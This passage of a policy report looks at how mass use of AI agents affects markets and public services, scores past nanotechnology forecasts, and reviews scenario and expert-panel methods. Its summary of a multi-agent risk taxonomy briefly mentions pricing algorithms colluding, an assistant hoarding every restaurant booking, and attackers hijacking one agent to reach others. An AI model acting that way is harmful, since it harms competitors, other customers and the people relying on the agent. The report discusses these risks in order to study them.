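Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere, and conclude that the other objections are not decisive against monoculture in general. In the hiring example, if the three employers have one vacancy each, they will hire three people whichever programs they use, so a shared error changes who goes without a job but not how many do. The roofers are a clearer case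 of waste, because identical choices leave capacity unused.

Higher prices may stop agents from all choosing the same provider. The popular roofer could charge more, and agents that care about cost would then look elsewhere. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, agents agreed extremely closely on the first day, but how long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. Assessors therefore need to know how quickly prices, capacities and ratings adjust, as well as whether agents share a model.

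### Institutions that adapt

Institutions often rely, without having planned to, on the effort of making a request to limit demand. A government department can offer free access to its records because few people will spend an afternoon writing a request. When an AI system can write one in a minute, more people send requests, and the department may introduce a fee, much as the restaurant introduced deposits.

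Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for such surges in 12 countries. They began with 2,288 government services and kept the cases that had a plausible mechanism, evidence of changed demand, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Of the 84 cases left, 50 involved more requests and 76 involved longer or more complex ones. Some letters to German social courts exceeded 4,000 pages. In nearly all the cases, people used language models to write text and then submitted it themselves, so this is mostly evidence about the effects of making writing easier, and not yet about agents that complete the whole process.

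The dataset cannot show how much of the extra demand AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and officials may notice AI-written letters more readily than forms filled in by an agent. The dataset is more informative about how institutions react. Governments had responded in just over half the cases, and in 14 cases they had made it harder to apply. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a consultation. In 21 cases, governments introduced AI tools of their own.

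Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most surges, but they note that the quickest measures to introduce, such as fees and compulsory appointments, deter poorer people and those less used to computers. A redesigned service with digital identity checks could avoid much of this, though it may take years to build. Governments that wait for a surge before acting may therefore have only the unfair measures available.

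Rules aimed at bots can affect people who never used one, as they have with driving tests. Until May 2026, a driving instructor could book a pupil's test. According to *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, only the learner can now do so, and the government has cut the number of changes allowed from six to two. Since June, learners have been able to move a test only to one of the three nearest centres, which limits anyone whose local centres are full.

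DVSA enforces the new rules by watching for unusual activity. It had suspended 1,178 licence numbers from online booking when it issued *New driving test booking rules*. By October the average wait had dropped below 20 weeks. But examiners had also carried out about 2.16 million tests in a year, and Jervis (2026), in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*, attributes the shorter wait to the extra tests. The extra tests raised S in the formulas, which shortens the queue whether or not the bots have gone.

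Private institutions adapt too. When the website Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, their letters matched the job advertisements more closely. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. A good letter had been a sign of ability or effort, but it became less informative once software could write it. Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead, which probably put newcomers at a disadvantage. An early test of the tool could have found that it improved letters without revealing that employers would rely on them less.

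Sellers can respond to AI assistants by changing prices. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market and found that sellers took back about a third of the savings that assistants had gained for their users. It detected no increase in what customers without assistants paid, although economic theory had suggested they would pay more.

### Why dose-response testing does not carry over

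Toxicologists can test a nanomaterial at several doses and plot a dose-response curve, which relates dose to harm. They can estimate the harm to a population by using the curve to find each person's expected harm and adding up the results. This works because one person's response does not normally depend on other people's doses.

A person's outcome depends on whether they use an agent and on what share of other people do. Let f(1, a) be a user's outcome when the share of other people using agents is a, and let f(0, a) be a non-user's. A very small pilot estimates f(1, 0) − f(0, 0), the gain from having an agent when almost nobody else does. A town deciding whether to give everyone an agent needs to know f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), the difference between universal use and none. At the test centre, the first difference is 75 percentage points and the second is zero.

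The benefit of using a nanomaterial can also depend on how much other people use it. If hospitals and clothing makers use antibacterial silver widely enough, bacteria may become resistant to it, which would make it less useful to each user. With agents, this kind of dependence is common wherever people compete or institutions can change their rules.

An assessor could instead treat the share of people who use agents as a dose given to a whole town. Each town would supply only one point on the dose-response curve, so the study would need many towns. The curve might also change direction. In one set of Ezaki and colleagues' experiments, warning five of 20 agents about likely congestion cut the average journey from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. A town can also respond to the experiment by passing a by-law, and the old curve would no longer apply.

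### Two maps of the risks

Researchers have tried to classify what can go wrong when many agents interact. The fullest attempt is a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

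- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together. Two self-driving cars both try to let an ambulance through, but one pulls left and the other right.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. One of the report's examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can decide later.
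- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they ought to compete. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in places with only two competitors.

They add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** a seller's agent knows about a car's faults and the buyer's agent does not.
- **Network effects:** an error passes from one agent to the next, or a flaw in one popular model affects thousands of agents at once.
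- **Selection pressures:** people keep whichever agents win for them, so aggressive agents may spread.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents react to one another in a loop. Trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents miss a good deal because neither can rely on the other's promise, or use binding threats to extort one.
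- **Emergent agency:** a group of agents has abilities or goals that no member has alone.
- **Multi-agent security:** an attacker takes over one agent and uses it to reach others.

Hammond and colleagues say that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. They also write from a mainly technical perspective and leave out most of the benefits. Their definition of conflict covers the test centre at full adoption, where all 400 applicants pay for agents and gain nothing. It fits less well at 5% adoption, where the 20 users gain what the other 380 lose. No slot is wasted, so nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, yet this is when people without agents begin to lose out. Their report treats unequal access to agents separately, as a question of ethics.

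*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. People may design an economy deliberately, or it may emerge as more people use agents. Permeability is how much the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. A sealed market built for an experiment is intentional and impermeable. If agents buy and sell alongside everyone else, the economy is emergent and fully permeable, and a crash among agents can spread to people's savings.

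Tomašev and colleagues expect the emergent, permeable kind unless someone intervenes. They note that no single company or government controls permeability, because it results from everyone's combined choices. They propose, among other measures, giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which agents could spend when they compete for the same thing. At the test centre, an applicant who needed a licence for a new job could outbid one who was in no hurry. The 100 slots might then go to the people who needed them most, although 300 applicants would still go without. Better agents might also bid more skilfully, and people without agents would need some other way to take part, as the paper acknowledges.

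Both classifications can help an assessor decide what to examine, such as whether the agents in a market share a model, whether they can react to one another faster than people can step in, and whether trouble among them would spread. Developers may not ask these questions unprompted. In a 2025 essay, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test their agents together.

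Neither classification predicts how likely a failure is, how large it will be, who will be harmed or how many users it takes to cause one. These depend on the particular market. The manager of the test centre could learn from Hammond and colleagues that booking agents might cause conflict, but would have to count the slots and applicants to learn that people without agents will get no slots once a quarter of applicants have agents.

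## Forecasts about nanotechnology compared with what happened

American officials invited predictions about nanotechnology's social effects at two workshops, in September 2000 and December 2003, and enough time has passed to check them. Scientists, economists, lawyers, philosophers and company managers attended the second workshop. The NSET Subcommittee, the federal committee that coordinated the NNI, published their conclusions in 2005 as *Nanotechnology: Societal Implications*. The participants disagreed about whether anyone could predict these effects. Many wrote only about what might happen, but some gave numbers and dates.

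A prediction can be right, wrong, or too vague to score. A warning can also be scored "possibly averted", but only if there is some evidence that people did something that could have prevented the harm.

### A trillion dollars of what?

The most famous forecast came out of the 2000 workshop. *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2001) states it as "about $1 trillion products will be affected by nanotechnology in 10-15 years", an estimate that relied on information from industry. People reworded the forecast as it spread, and the NSF came to expect an economic impact of more than $1 trillion by 2015.

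Mihail Roco, an engineer at the NSF, proposed the NNI to the White House in 1999, co-edited the report of the 2000 workshop and has since checked its forecast himself. Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, draws on industry surveys and expert judgement to estimate worldwide revenue. The growth rates follow from those estimates:

| Year | Estimated revenue | Average yearly growth since the previous estimate |
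|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $30 billion | – |
| 2010 | $335 billion | 27% |
| 2013 | $1,190 billion | 53% |
| 2020 | $3,000 billion | 14% |

On these figures the forecast came true two years early. But revenue more than tripled between 2010 and 2013, and then growth slowed sharply. Sales may have surged for those three years, or the survey may have begun to count more kinds of product. If revenue had kept growing at 27% a year after 2010, it would have reached about $1.1 trillion in 2015, just enough to meet the forecast, but at 14% it would have reached only about $650 billion.

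The 2001 forecast also put the number of nanotechnology workers at two million, and Roco's estimate for 2013 is 2.4 million. Both numbers come from dividing revenue by $500,000 per worker, so the success of the worker forecast follows from that of the revenue forecast and is not a separate one.

The definition of revenue matters more than the growth rate. Roco counts products that could not compete without nanotechnology, at the full price of the first device that contains the nanoscale part. Suppose a $30,000 car has a $300 catalytic converter, and the converter contains $20 of nanoscale catalyst. With an older catalyst, the converter would have sold for $285. For a million such cars, an analyst could report any of these totals:

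- **Cars affected by nanotechnology:** $30 billion.
- **Converters that depend on it:** $300 million.
- **The nanoscale catalyst:** $20 million.
- **The extra amount buyers pay for the better converter:** $15 million.

Roco's method gives the second total. The 2001 wording, "affected by", would allow the first, which is 2,000 times the last. Roco acknowledges that the value of the nanoscale parts is hard to separate from that of the devices. If the parts made up a tenth of the price, their 2013 total would be $119 billion and the forecast would have failed badly.

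The definition of nanotechnology is broad enough that Roco counts computer chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres. By 2020 these brought in about $350 billion of the chip industry's $410 billion. For 2010 their share is 60%, or 30% if we count only chips with what Roco calls nanoscale behaviour. The 2010 figures put total chip revenue at $150 billion, about half of worldwide sales that year, so the two years do not seem to cover the same market.

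Chipmakers had been shrinking the components on their chips for decades before the NNI existed. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, told the 2003 workshop that they would keep doing so whatever happened in basic nanoscience. A company's processors could therefore come to count as nanotechnology just because their components had become a little smaller. As early as 2003, Roco credited Intel with $20 billion of revenue from nanotechnology, about two-thirds of the company's sales.

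Economists at the same workshop had warned against this kind of counting. Better materials and cheaper computing would affect nearly all goods, they wrote, but no macroeconomist would conclude that nanotechnology had produced nearly all output. They wanted to know how much more a country could make from the same labour and capital than it could have without nanotechnology. Nobody has calculated this, so by their standard we can't say whether the forecast came true.

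Roco did make one forecast of the kind they wanted. He estimated that by 2015 nanotechnology would be raising productivity by at least 1 per cent a year. American output per hour grew by only about 1 per cent a year in the first half of the 2010s, far more slowly than around 2000. For Roco to have been right about the United States, nanotechnology would have had to account for practically all of that growth.

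### Hits, misses and claims nobody can score

Other forecasts came from outside the workshops. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation that called for a moratorium, complained in the early 2000s that nobody had enough data to know how nanoscale materials already in use affected the environment. The National Academies' *Implications of Emerging Micro- and Nanotechnologies* (2002), written with the US Air Force in mind, looked at how long chips could keep shrinking.

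Some claims were so vague that they could hardly have failed. The Foresight Institute's *nanotechnology and societal transformation* quotes a paper from the 2000 workshop predicting that the effects on society will be "far-reaching and profound" if even a small proportion of the expected advances arrive. The prediction includes no date and no way to measure how profound the effects are.

| Claim | Source and date | What happened | Verdict |
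|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology will affect about $1 trillion of products in 10–15 years | *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, 2001 | $1.19 trillion in 2013, counting whole devices | Right on that definition |
| Nanotechnology will raise productivity by at least 1% a year by 2015 | NSET Subcommittee, 2003 workshop (Roco) | American productivity grew by only about 1% a year in all | Almost certainly wrong |
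| About half of pharmaceuticals will depend on nanotechnology by 2015 | NSET Subcommittee, 2003 workshop (Roco) | Roco estimates 15% in 2010 and 50% in 2020 | Probably wrong on the date |
| Chips may need a new technology before 2016 | National Academies, 2002 | Silicon chips kept improving | Wrong, though hedged |
| 15 petabits of storage will cost $250,000 in 2010 | NSET Subcommittee, 2003 workshop (Whitesides) | Bare hard disks cost somewhat less | Right |
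| Self-copying machines could consume the natural world | Bill Joy, 2000 | Nobody has built one | Wrong so far |
| Technology will enhance learning and the senses by 2015 | NSET Subcommittee, 2003 workshop (Roco) | Brain implants were still for patients | Wrong, if it meant changes to healthy bodies |
| Some carbon nanotubes damage the lungs | NSET Subcommittee, 2003 workshop (ethics panel) | Later animal studies agreed | Right |
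| Nobody has enough data on the environmental effects of nanoscale materials | ETC Group, early 2000s | Toxicologists had barely begun | Right at the time |
| Public hostility could block nanotechnology, as with modified crops | NSET Subcommittee, 2003 workshop (several panels) | No comparable backlash | Possibly averted |
| Nanotechnology will help to separate rich nations from poor ones | NSET Subcommittee, 2003 workshop (Whitesides) | Evidence on both sides | Too vague to score |
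| The effects on society will be far-reaching and profound | Workshop paper quoted by the Foresight Institute, 2000 | Nobody said how to tell | Too vague to score |

These claims are a small, non-random sample of hundreds, so the share that proved correct doesn't show how often forecasts about nanotechnology were right.

### Self-copying machines, enhancement and toxic particles

Scientists at the 2003 workshop dismissed self-copying machines. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, called the public's focus on them "utterly wrongheaded". Whitesides explained that a submarine 100 nanometres long, of the kind futurists imagined hunting cancer cells, would be only a few hundred atoms from end to end. That is too few for an engine, a steering system and a sensor, let alone the equipment to build a copy. Living cells can copy themselves, but they are about a hundred times as long as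 the submarine.

Marburger expected the most common nanomaterials to be passive structures fixed inside another material, and most of them were, in products such as tyres, coatings and composites. Joy's warning probably didn't prevent anything here, because no engineer had a working design to give up.

Predictions of human enhancement did worse. Philip Bond, the commerce official who had wanted to deal with ethical concerns early, imagined people with infrared eyesight and governments that required enhancements for commercial or military advantage. Bond, who was 47 and had begun to forget names, said he would sometimes like to plug in extra memory. No such brain implant came on sale, but within a few years he could look up names on a phone. Whitesides came closer when he expected cheap storage to make finding information more important than knowing it. Both men saw what people would want,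 but Bond guessed the wrong device, and most of his ethical questions depended on it being inside the body.

The warning about toxicity was based on experiments with a material that already existed. Members of the ethics panel cited studies in which one form of carbon nanotube had damaged the lungs of rats and mice under certain conditions, and they asked for more research. In 2008 other researchers reported that long, stiff nanotubes caused inflammation in mice similar to that caused by asbestos fibres. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but it had too little evidence to classify the others. The panel was therefore right to warn of a hazard and to limit the warning to certain nanotubes.

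Whether nanotubes would become "the next asbestos" depends on how many people breathe them in. Nobody has reported a wave of disease. Employers and regulators took precautions, which may have prevented one. It is also too early to rule one out, because asbestos usually causes cancer decades after exposure.

The ETC Group's complaint about missing data was fair. In the 2004 financial year, the Environmental Protection Agency received about $5 million of the NNI's $989 million. Researchers later caught up to some extent. American authors published about 1,185 papers on nanotoxicity in 2020, by Roco's count.

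### The backlash that did not come

Several panels at the 2003 workshop feared a public revolt against nanotechnology. The panel on quality of life recalled the "debacle in Europe" over genetically modified crops, which agricultural companies had introduced without public support. Another panel worried that people who disliked modified crops or cloning would come to dislike nanotechnology by association. A third thought that public hostility could push research into countries with fewer scruples. Bond compared fear to a virus that spreads from the public to its elected representatives.

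Nothing on that scale happened. Campaigners asked for a moratorium and a few extremists attacked researchers, but shoppers did not organise a boycott like the one against genetically modified food. The US government had spent about $40 billion on the National Nanotechnology Initiative by 2023.

After 2003 the government paid for citizens' panels, museum programmes and research on social concerns, so backers of public engagement can argue that the warnings led to action that prevented a public backlash. But very few people attended the panels, and surveys during the 2000s repeatedly found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Engagement could have calmed the wider public only indirectly, for instance by leading officials or companies to drop a product that would have caused outrage, and nobody has produced a convincing example of this.

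There are simpler explanations than public engagement for the calm over nanotechnology. Participants at the workshop noted that many customers probably did not know they were buying nanomaterials. Products such as stronger tennis rackets also benefited their buyers, whereas the first genetically modified crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies. And opponents of modified crops could target one well-known company, Monsanto, while thousands of unrelated firms used nanotechnology. Comparing countries would help to test whether engagement mattered. If countries that did not consult the public stayed as calm as those that consulted widely, engagement probably did not cause the calm.

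The panel on social scenarios wrote two stories about the next 10 to 20 years, assuming in both that the public would have an opinion about nanotechnology. In the smooth one, strong public involvement helps society adopt useful products and cope with surprises. In the rough one, institutions leave the public out, people come to distrust scientists and companies, and some forms of nanotechnology may be abandoned almost for good. Neither story matches what happened. Most people took little part, but adoption was fairly smooth anyway, perhaps because so few of them noticed it.

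### Rich and poor

Whitesides said that nanotechnology, like other new technologies, would "inevitably" widen the gap between wealthy nations and the rest. The quality-of-life panel thought it might spread wealth more evenly but also warned that it might widen the gap, so no outcome could have proved the workshop wrong.

The evidence is mixed. China now publishes more nanotechnology papers than any other country, and the American share fell from 25% in 2010 to about 13% in 2022, according to Roco. African countries together published slightly more than Japan in 2022. Cheap phones, whose chips fall under Roco's definition of nanotechnology, have reached hundreds of millions of poor people. But rich countries bought most of the early supply of covid-19 vaccines, some of which relied on nanoscale particles. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received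 a dose of any covid-19 vaccine.

A forecaster could have made the claim testable by naming a product and the size of the gap between rich and poor countries. For example, the forecaster could have predicted that, ten years after the first nanotechnology-based vaccine went on sale, people in the richest fifth of countries would be at least twice as likely to have had it as people in the poorest fifth.

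### What the workshops missed

A forecaster can fail to foresee a technology or fail to foresee how people will respond to it, and one failure can happen without the other.

Forecasters sometimes predicted the social effects of computer chips better than the technology itself. The National Academies' panel saw no clear way to keep improving chips beyond 2016. Roco recalled that in 2000 people had expected physical limits to stop progress in silicon by the end of the decade, and that by 2003 they were hoping for another ten years or more. Whitesides said at the 2003 workshop that memory would become almost free, that everyone would be connected to everyone else all the time, and that other people would be able to find out where you were and what you had done. He ranked privacy among the most urgent ethical problems. The nanotechnology programme therefore did consider the social consequences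 of small chips.

Whitesides thought that "a few millions of dollars" would buy enough storage for the genome of every American. At the price and genome size he gave, it would have cost about $480 million. He was right about the direction of change, and his hundredfold error did not matter much because prices were falling so fast.

His talk leaves out how much of this information people would hand over themselves. He described databases that others would fill with credit card records, telephone logs and travel histories. Within a few years, people were posting their photographs, friendships and opinions on websites that made money from advertising. This behaviour was a response to cheap storage and constant connection, and it was harder to foresee than either of those developments.

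In an mRNA vaccine, tiny particles of fat protect genetic instructions on their way into cells. Participants in 2003 expected nanotechnology to help deliver drugs to the right part of the body, but the panels on quality of life, social scenarios and public interaction did not discuss vaccines. The omission is understandable, since by 2000 researchers had tested mRNA treatments only in animals.

The public response to the covid vaccines was easier to foresee. Tens of millions of American adults refused them, and some employers dismissed workers who did. By 2003 British parents had been refusing the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for several years because of a false claim that it caused autism. Anyone who expected nanotechnology to produce new medicines could have asked what would happen if people refused one. The social scenarios panel observed that doctors ignore some excellent treatments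 and rush to adopt others, but it did not consider patients. Its examples of public resistance were genetically modified crops, stem cells and nuclear power.

The vaccines also make it harder to judge whether there was a backlash against nanotechnology. Roco lists them among its successes. If we count them as achievements, we should also count the opposition to them, which would mean that a large backlash did occur. Most people who refused the vaccines were not objecting to nanoscale particles, but phones are counted as an achievement of nanotechnology even though most people who buy one are not choosing it for that reason.

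Economists at the workshop used the car to show how societies adjust to an invention. They described how carriage makers went out of business, delivery firms grew and demand for petrol rose, and concluded that society as a whole had clearly benefited. They followed the effects through markets, where they knew what to look for, but did not mention how the car changed towns, including the growth of suburbs and shopping centres and the introduction of parking rules.

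Crow and Sarewitz had identified part of the problem at the 2000 workshop, when they pointed out that some people worked on innovation and others on responding to its effects, but hardly anyone tried to understand how the two were related. Michael Crow became president of Arizona State University in 2002, and CNS-ASU opened there in 2005 to study that relationship.

### Forecasts about AI agents that someone could score

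"AI agents will transform eating out" has the same faults as the vaguer forecasts about nanotechnology. Here is a version that could turn out wrong: "On 31 December 2029, if agents make at least 40% of online dinner bookings in Chicago, at least half of the city's restaurants that take online bookings will charge a deposit for a Friday table for two." It has four parts:

- **The population** is Chicago restaurants that take online bookings. A forecast about "restaurants" would let the forecaster choose between fast-food counters and expensive dining rooms afterwards.
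- **The level of adoption** is 40% of online bookings. If agents make only 15% of them by 2029, the forecast is void, and the forecaster gets neither credit nor blame.
- **The measure** is the share of restaurants that charge a deposit. A researcher could phone 200 of them at random, which would give an answer accurate to within about seven percentage points.
- **The date** stops the forecaster from saying "not yet" for ever.

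Adoption will probably be the hardest part to establish. Booking companies can count reservations, but they may not be able to tell an agent from its owner when it uses the owner's account. The forecaster also has to define "agent" in advance. Otherwise, if a booking website added a chatbot, all its customers could be counted as agent users, much as processors came to count as nanotechnology when their parts shrank below 100 nanometres.

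Restaurants might also start charging deposits for another reason, such as a rise in no-shows. To show that agents were responsible, the forecaster could predict, for example, that the share of restaurants charging deposits will be at least 20 percentage points higher in cities where agents make most bookings than in similar cities where they make few.

Somebody might also heed the warning. Chicago might respond to the forecast by limiting how often agents can check for tables. The forecaster could allow for this by publishing two forecasts, one for a city that does nothing and one for a city that sets a limit. Only one would apply to Chicago, but other cities might choose differently.

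Forecasters should also attach probabilities and make many forecasts. An 80% forecast for a single event can be defended whatever happens, but if a forecaster gives 50 separate events an 80% chance each, about 40 should occur. If only 20 do, the forecaster can't plausibly blame bad luck. It also helps if someone with no stake in the answer scores the forecasts.

Forecasts in dollars need the most care. If an agent books a $200 dinner and the agent's maker earns a $1 fee, an analyst could credit agents with $200 of spending, $1 of revenue, or nothing if the diner would have eaten there anyway.

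## Scenario exercises and expert panels

A forecast can be scored only if someone has thought to make it. The 2003 panel on social scenarios, for example, never thought of patients refusing a vaccine. CNS-ASU looked for such overlooked consequences by describing future products and asking people what might follow from them. Other organisations question panels of experts, and researchers now do the same for AI.

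### How CNS-ASU wrote its scenes

The centre's main foresight project, NanoFutures, produced "scenes", which were short descriptions of products that did not yet exist. Selin (2011), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, explains how the team made them. They began by collecting claims from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and wrote up ten products in the style of technical sales literature. Six remained after scientists had checked them:

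- a printer that builds living tissue with its own blood vessels, for making new organs
- a brain chip that feeds information to its owner during rest
- a system that reads the DNA in sewage to screen a whole population
- a detector that tracks the proteins in a person's body for signs of disease before any symptoms
- a drug for prisoners that limits their movement if they cross a boundary
- artificial eyes that can magnify, see infrared and work at night.

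Selin's team deliberately left out the politics, economy and plot of a traditional scenario. They explained how the disease detector worked but not who could afford it, so that readers would raise their own concerns.

Scientists and engineers at Arizona State then checked the drafts in small workshops. They considered whether each product was possible given current knowledge, whether the description was accurate and whether there was a better way to get the same result. They also worked backwards from the product to the research it would need, listing the obstacles and estimating when someone might overcome them. Sometimes this led to a neater design, in which case the team rewrote the scene. Finally, the scientists suggested search terms, and colleagues at Georgia Tech searched 4,700 publications for them to find out who was already doing related work.

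These checks could catch technical errors, but they were a poor guide to whether a product would ever arrive, because publications show only that someone is paying for the research, which may still fail. The reviewers were also an unusual group, since most of them already knew the centre or had worked on science policy. Selin's team had tried a mass mailing and delivered the scenes by hand, but ended up relying on personal contacts. Scientists who thought the exercise was a waste of time presumably stayed away. Selin argues that the usual alternative is worse, because researchers often predict what more money for their own field will do for society and nobody checks those predictions.

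The last stage was public discussion. The centre put the scenes on a website in May 2008, sent 846 e-mails inviting nanotechnology researchers to comment, and also appealed to community groups. By July it had received 78 comments, an average of 13 per scene. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009* calls this "obviously disappointing", because the team had hoped to start a conversation that would continue without them. Scenes can also be used to brief citizens' panels, whose members have agreed to read them.

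Some of the 78 comments were good, though. One person expected the disease detector to be too expensive for poor people and so widen health inequalities. Another expected doctors to treat many patients for diseases their bodies would have fought off anyway, making some of them ill. Both are higher-order effects, but the inequality is worst while only the rich have detectors, and the unnecessary treatment grows as more people get them. The scene did not specify how many people owned a detector, so each commenter had to assume a number.

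That omission would matter more with AI agents. A reader of a scene about an agent that books restaurant tables will probably imagine getting a table. An author could bring out the other effects by writing the scene three times, for a city where one diner in a hundred has an agent, one where half do, and one where nearly all do.

Most commenters reasoned from existing technologies. They compared the brain chip with pacemakers, which researchers had shown they could hack, and the disease detector with genetic tests, whose results insurers might demand to see. This reasoning avoids much of Nordmann's objection because it starts from events that have happened.

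### Three workshops and a laboratory that changed its focus

CNS-ASU also ran three scenario workshops, each for a particular group of researchers. One was for a laboratory building a table-top device to diagnose disease before symptoms appear. Another was for an energy group preparing to enter a competition to turn sunlight into liquid fuel without plants or other organisms. In October 2008 the centre held the third for itself and imagined four long-term futures for anticipatory governance.

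At that workshop the staff looked for actions that would make sense in all four futures, a common way to use scenarios when nobody knows which future is most likely. According to CNS-ASU, they decided, among other things, to train more people, reach wider audiences and grow. These may have been sensible choices, but the centre was planning its next period of funding, and most organisations in that position would have made the same choices without scenarios.

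The diagnostics workshop matters more, because it supports the centre's best claim that foresight changed a technology. The laboratory wanted to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for biomarkers, substances whose levels can reveal a disease. Scientists, medical practitioners and health policy specialists took part. Selin wrote a report on the workshop, *The Future of Medical Diagnostics* (2008), and sent it to the members of the president's council of science advisers at the request of a former council staff member.

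Guston writes that the workshop "led to changes in research focus" among the scientists, and his slides for a 2011 talk, *Anticipatory Governance*, list a changed research agenda and strategy as an outcome of foresight. He doesn't say in either place what the laboratory stopped doing, what it did instead or whether the scientists themselves credited the workshop. So the evidence is a brief statement by the director of the centre that ran the workshop. The centre's annual report describes an engineering student and a professor whose work the centre had influenced, but that passage does not mention the diagnostics laboratory. The omission proves little, since the report covers a single year.

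Guston's statement is believable, because doctors could easily have told the scientists something useful, for instance that an early warning of an incurable disease would do patients little good. But laboratories often change direction for other reasons, such as a failed experiment or the end of a grant. The laboratory's grant applications from before and after the workshop would help to show whether the workshop made the difference, especially if the later ones took up a point first raised there. For now, his statement is weak evidence that scenarios can redirect research and no evidence about whether the public ended up with a better device.

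### Plausible to whom?

The NanoFutures team wanted scenes that were provocative but not absurd, and found that hardly anyone had worked out what makes a future plausible. The centre therefore started the Plausibility Project, held an international workshop in November 2009 and began a collaboration with an institute at Oxford.

Guston suggested that plausibility might complement probability, or even replace it, when people compare several possible futures. He also thought plausibility dealt better with the ways people use a technology, which risk assessments handle badly. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but nobody has comparable records for brain chips. Probabilities can also end a discussion too early, since people tend to plan for the most likely future and forget the rest.

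But somebody has to decide what counts as plausible, and Guston's slides list "Plausible to whom?" as one of the open questions. Another is whether a plausible future has to agree with conventional wisdom. If it does, the method would exclude the surprises it is meant to find.

In NanoFutures, scientists judged whether a product could work, and everyone else judged what it might do to society. Von Schomberg (2011), in *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy*, replied that good public policy also depends on identifying the social problems scientists have in mind, which they often leave unstated. An engineer who approves the disease detector may be assuming that people die because doctors diagnose them too late, but a faster diagnosis would not help much in a town with no doctor.

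Scenarios can also mislead people about how likely they are, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the break in relations alone.

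Scenarios can add to a list of possible effects, but they cannot rank those effects by likelihood. CNS-ASU's researchers counted and charted the words and themes in their 78 comments. The results showed what the commenters cared about, but not whether unequal access to the detector was more likely than unnecessary treatment. An official with money to study only one of these effects would have to choose on other grounds.

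### Starting from products on sale

In 2005 the Woodrow Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, and the Pew Charitable Trusts started the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which began instead with existing products. Its staff listed consumer products whose makers advertised nanotechnology, and the published list grew from about 200 products in 2006 to more than 1,000 in 2009. Officials and journalists could see from it that nanotechnology was already being sold in things like socks and sunscreen. This was close to what Nordmann and Rip were asking for, since it directed attention to particular materials that people were using.

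The project also looked further ahead. Its report *Nanofrontiers* (2007), by Karen Schmidt, drew on interviews and a meeting of experts to describe what nanotechnology might do for energy, medicine and clean water. Evan Michelson later wrote a book that presents the project as an example of anticipatory governance in practice. Like Guston, he was judging an organisation he had worked for.

A list of products does not show how many people use each one. A sunscreen that millions of people bought counted the same as a tennis racket that hardly anybody bought. The list also depended on makers' own claims, so it missed companies that used nanomaterials without saying so. Guston had a different complaint: the listed products gave little hint of the revolution that investors were paying for, which was one reason he wrote scenes. But many higher-order effects come from dull products that spread widely,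 so a similar list of AI agents would be more useful if it recorded how many tasks each one carries out.

### Expert panels

If scenarios cannot rank effects by likelihood, experts might. The best-known way to question them is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Suppose an organiser wants to know what share of restaurants will charge deposits once agents make 40% of bookings:

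1. Twenty restaurant managers and engineers each send in an estimate and a reason, without learning who else is on the panel.
2. The organiser sends everyone the middle estimate, the range and the reasons.
3. Each member answers again, and can either change the estimate or defend it.
4. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop moving.

Anonymity keeps people from deferring to the most senior member, and the feedback lets one manager's knowledge reach the other 19. If the estimates start between 5% and 90% and finish between 35% and 55%, the panel has converged. The answer may still be wrong, because members sometimes move towards the middle just to stop having to justify their estimates.

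In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) studied how Europe should govern AI, whereas most Delphi studies of AI concern its use in one field, such as medicine or teaching. They ran a policy Delphi, a variant that aims to bring out disagreements about policy without trying to settle them. Of the 203 specialists they invited in 2024, 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both.

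The members rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, and the two ratings often differed. For example, 86% wanted strong international bodies or treaties on AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought they were likely. Most members (81%) expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up. When asked what would keep the European Union's AI Act useful as the technology changed, 84% considered money and staff for enforcement important. Only 61% thought the same of a definition of AI that favours no particular technology, which European lawmakers had emphasised.

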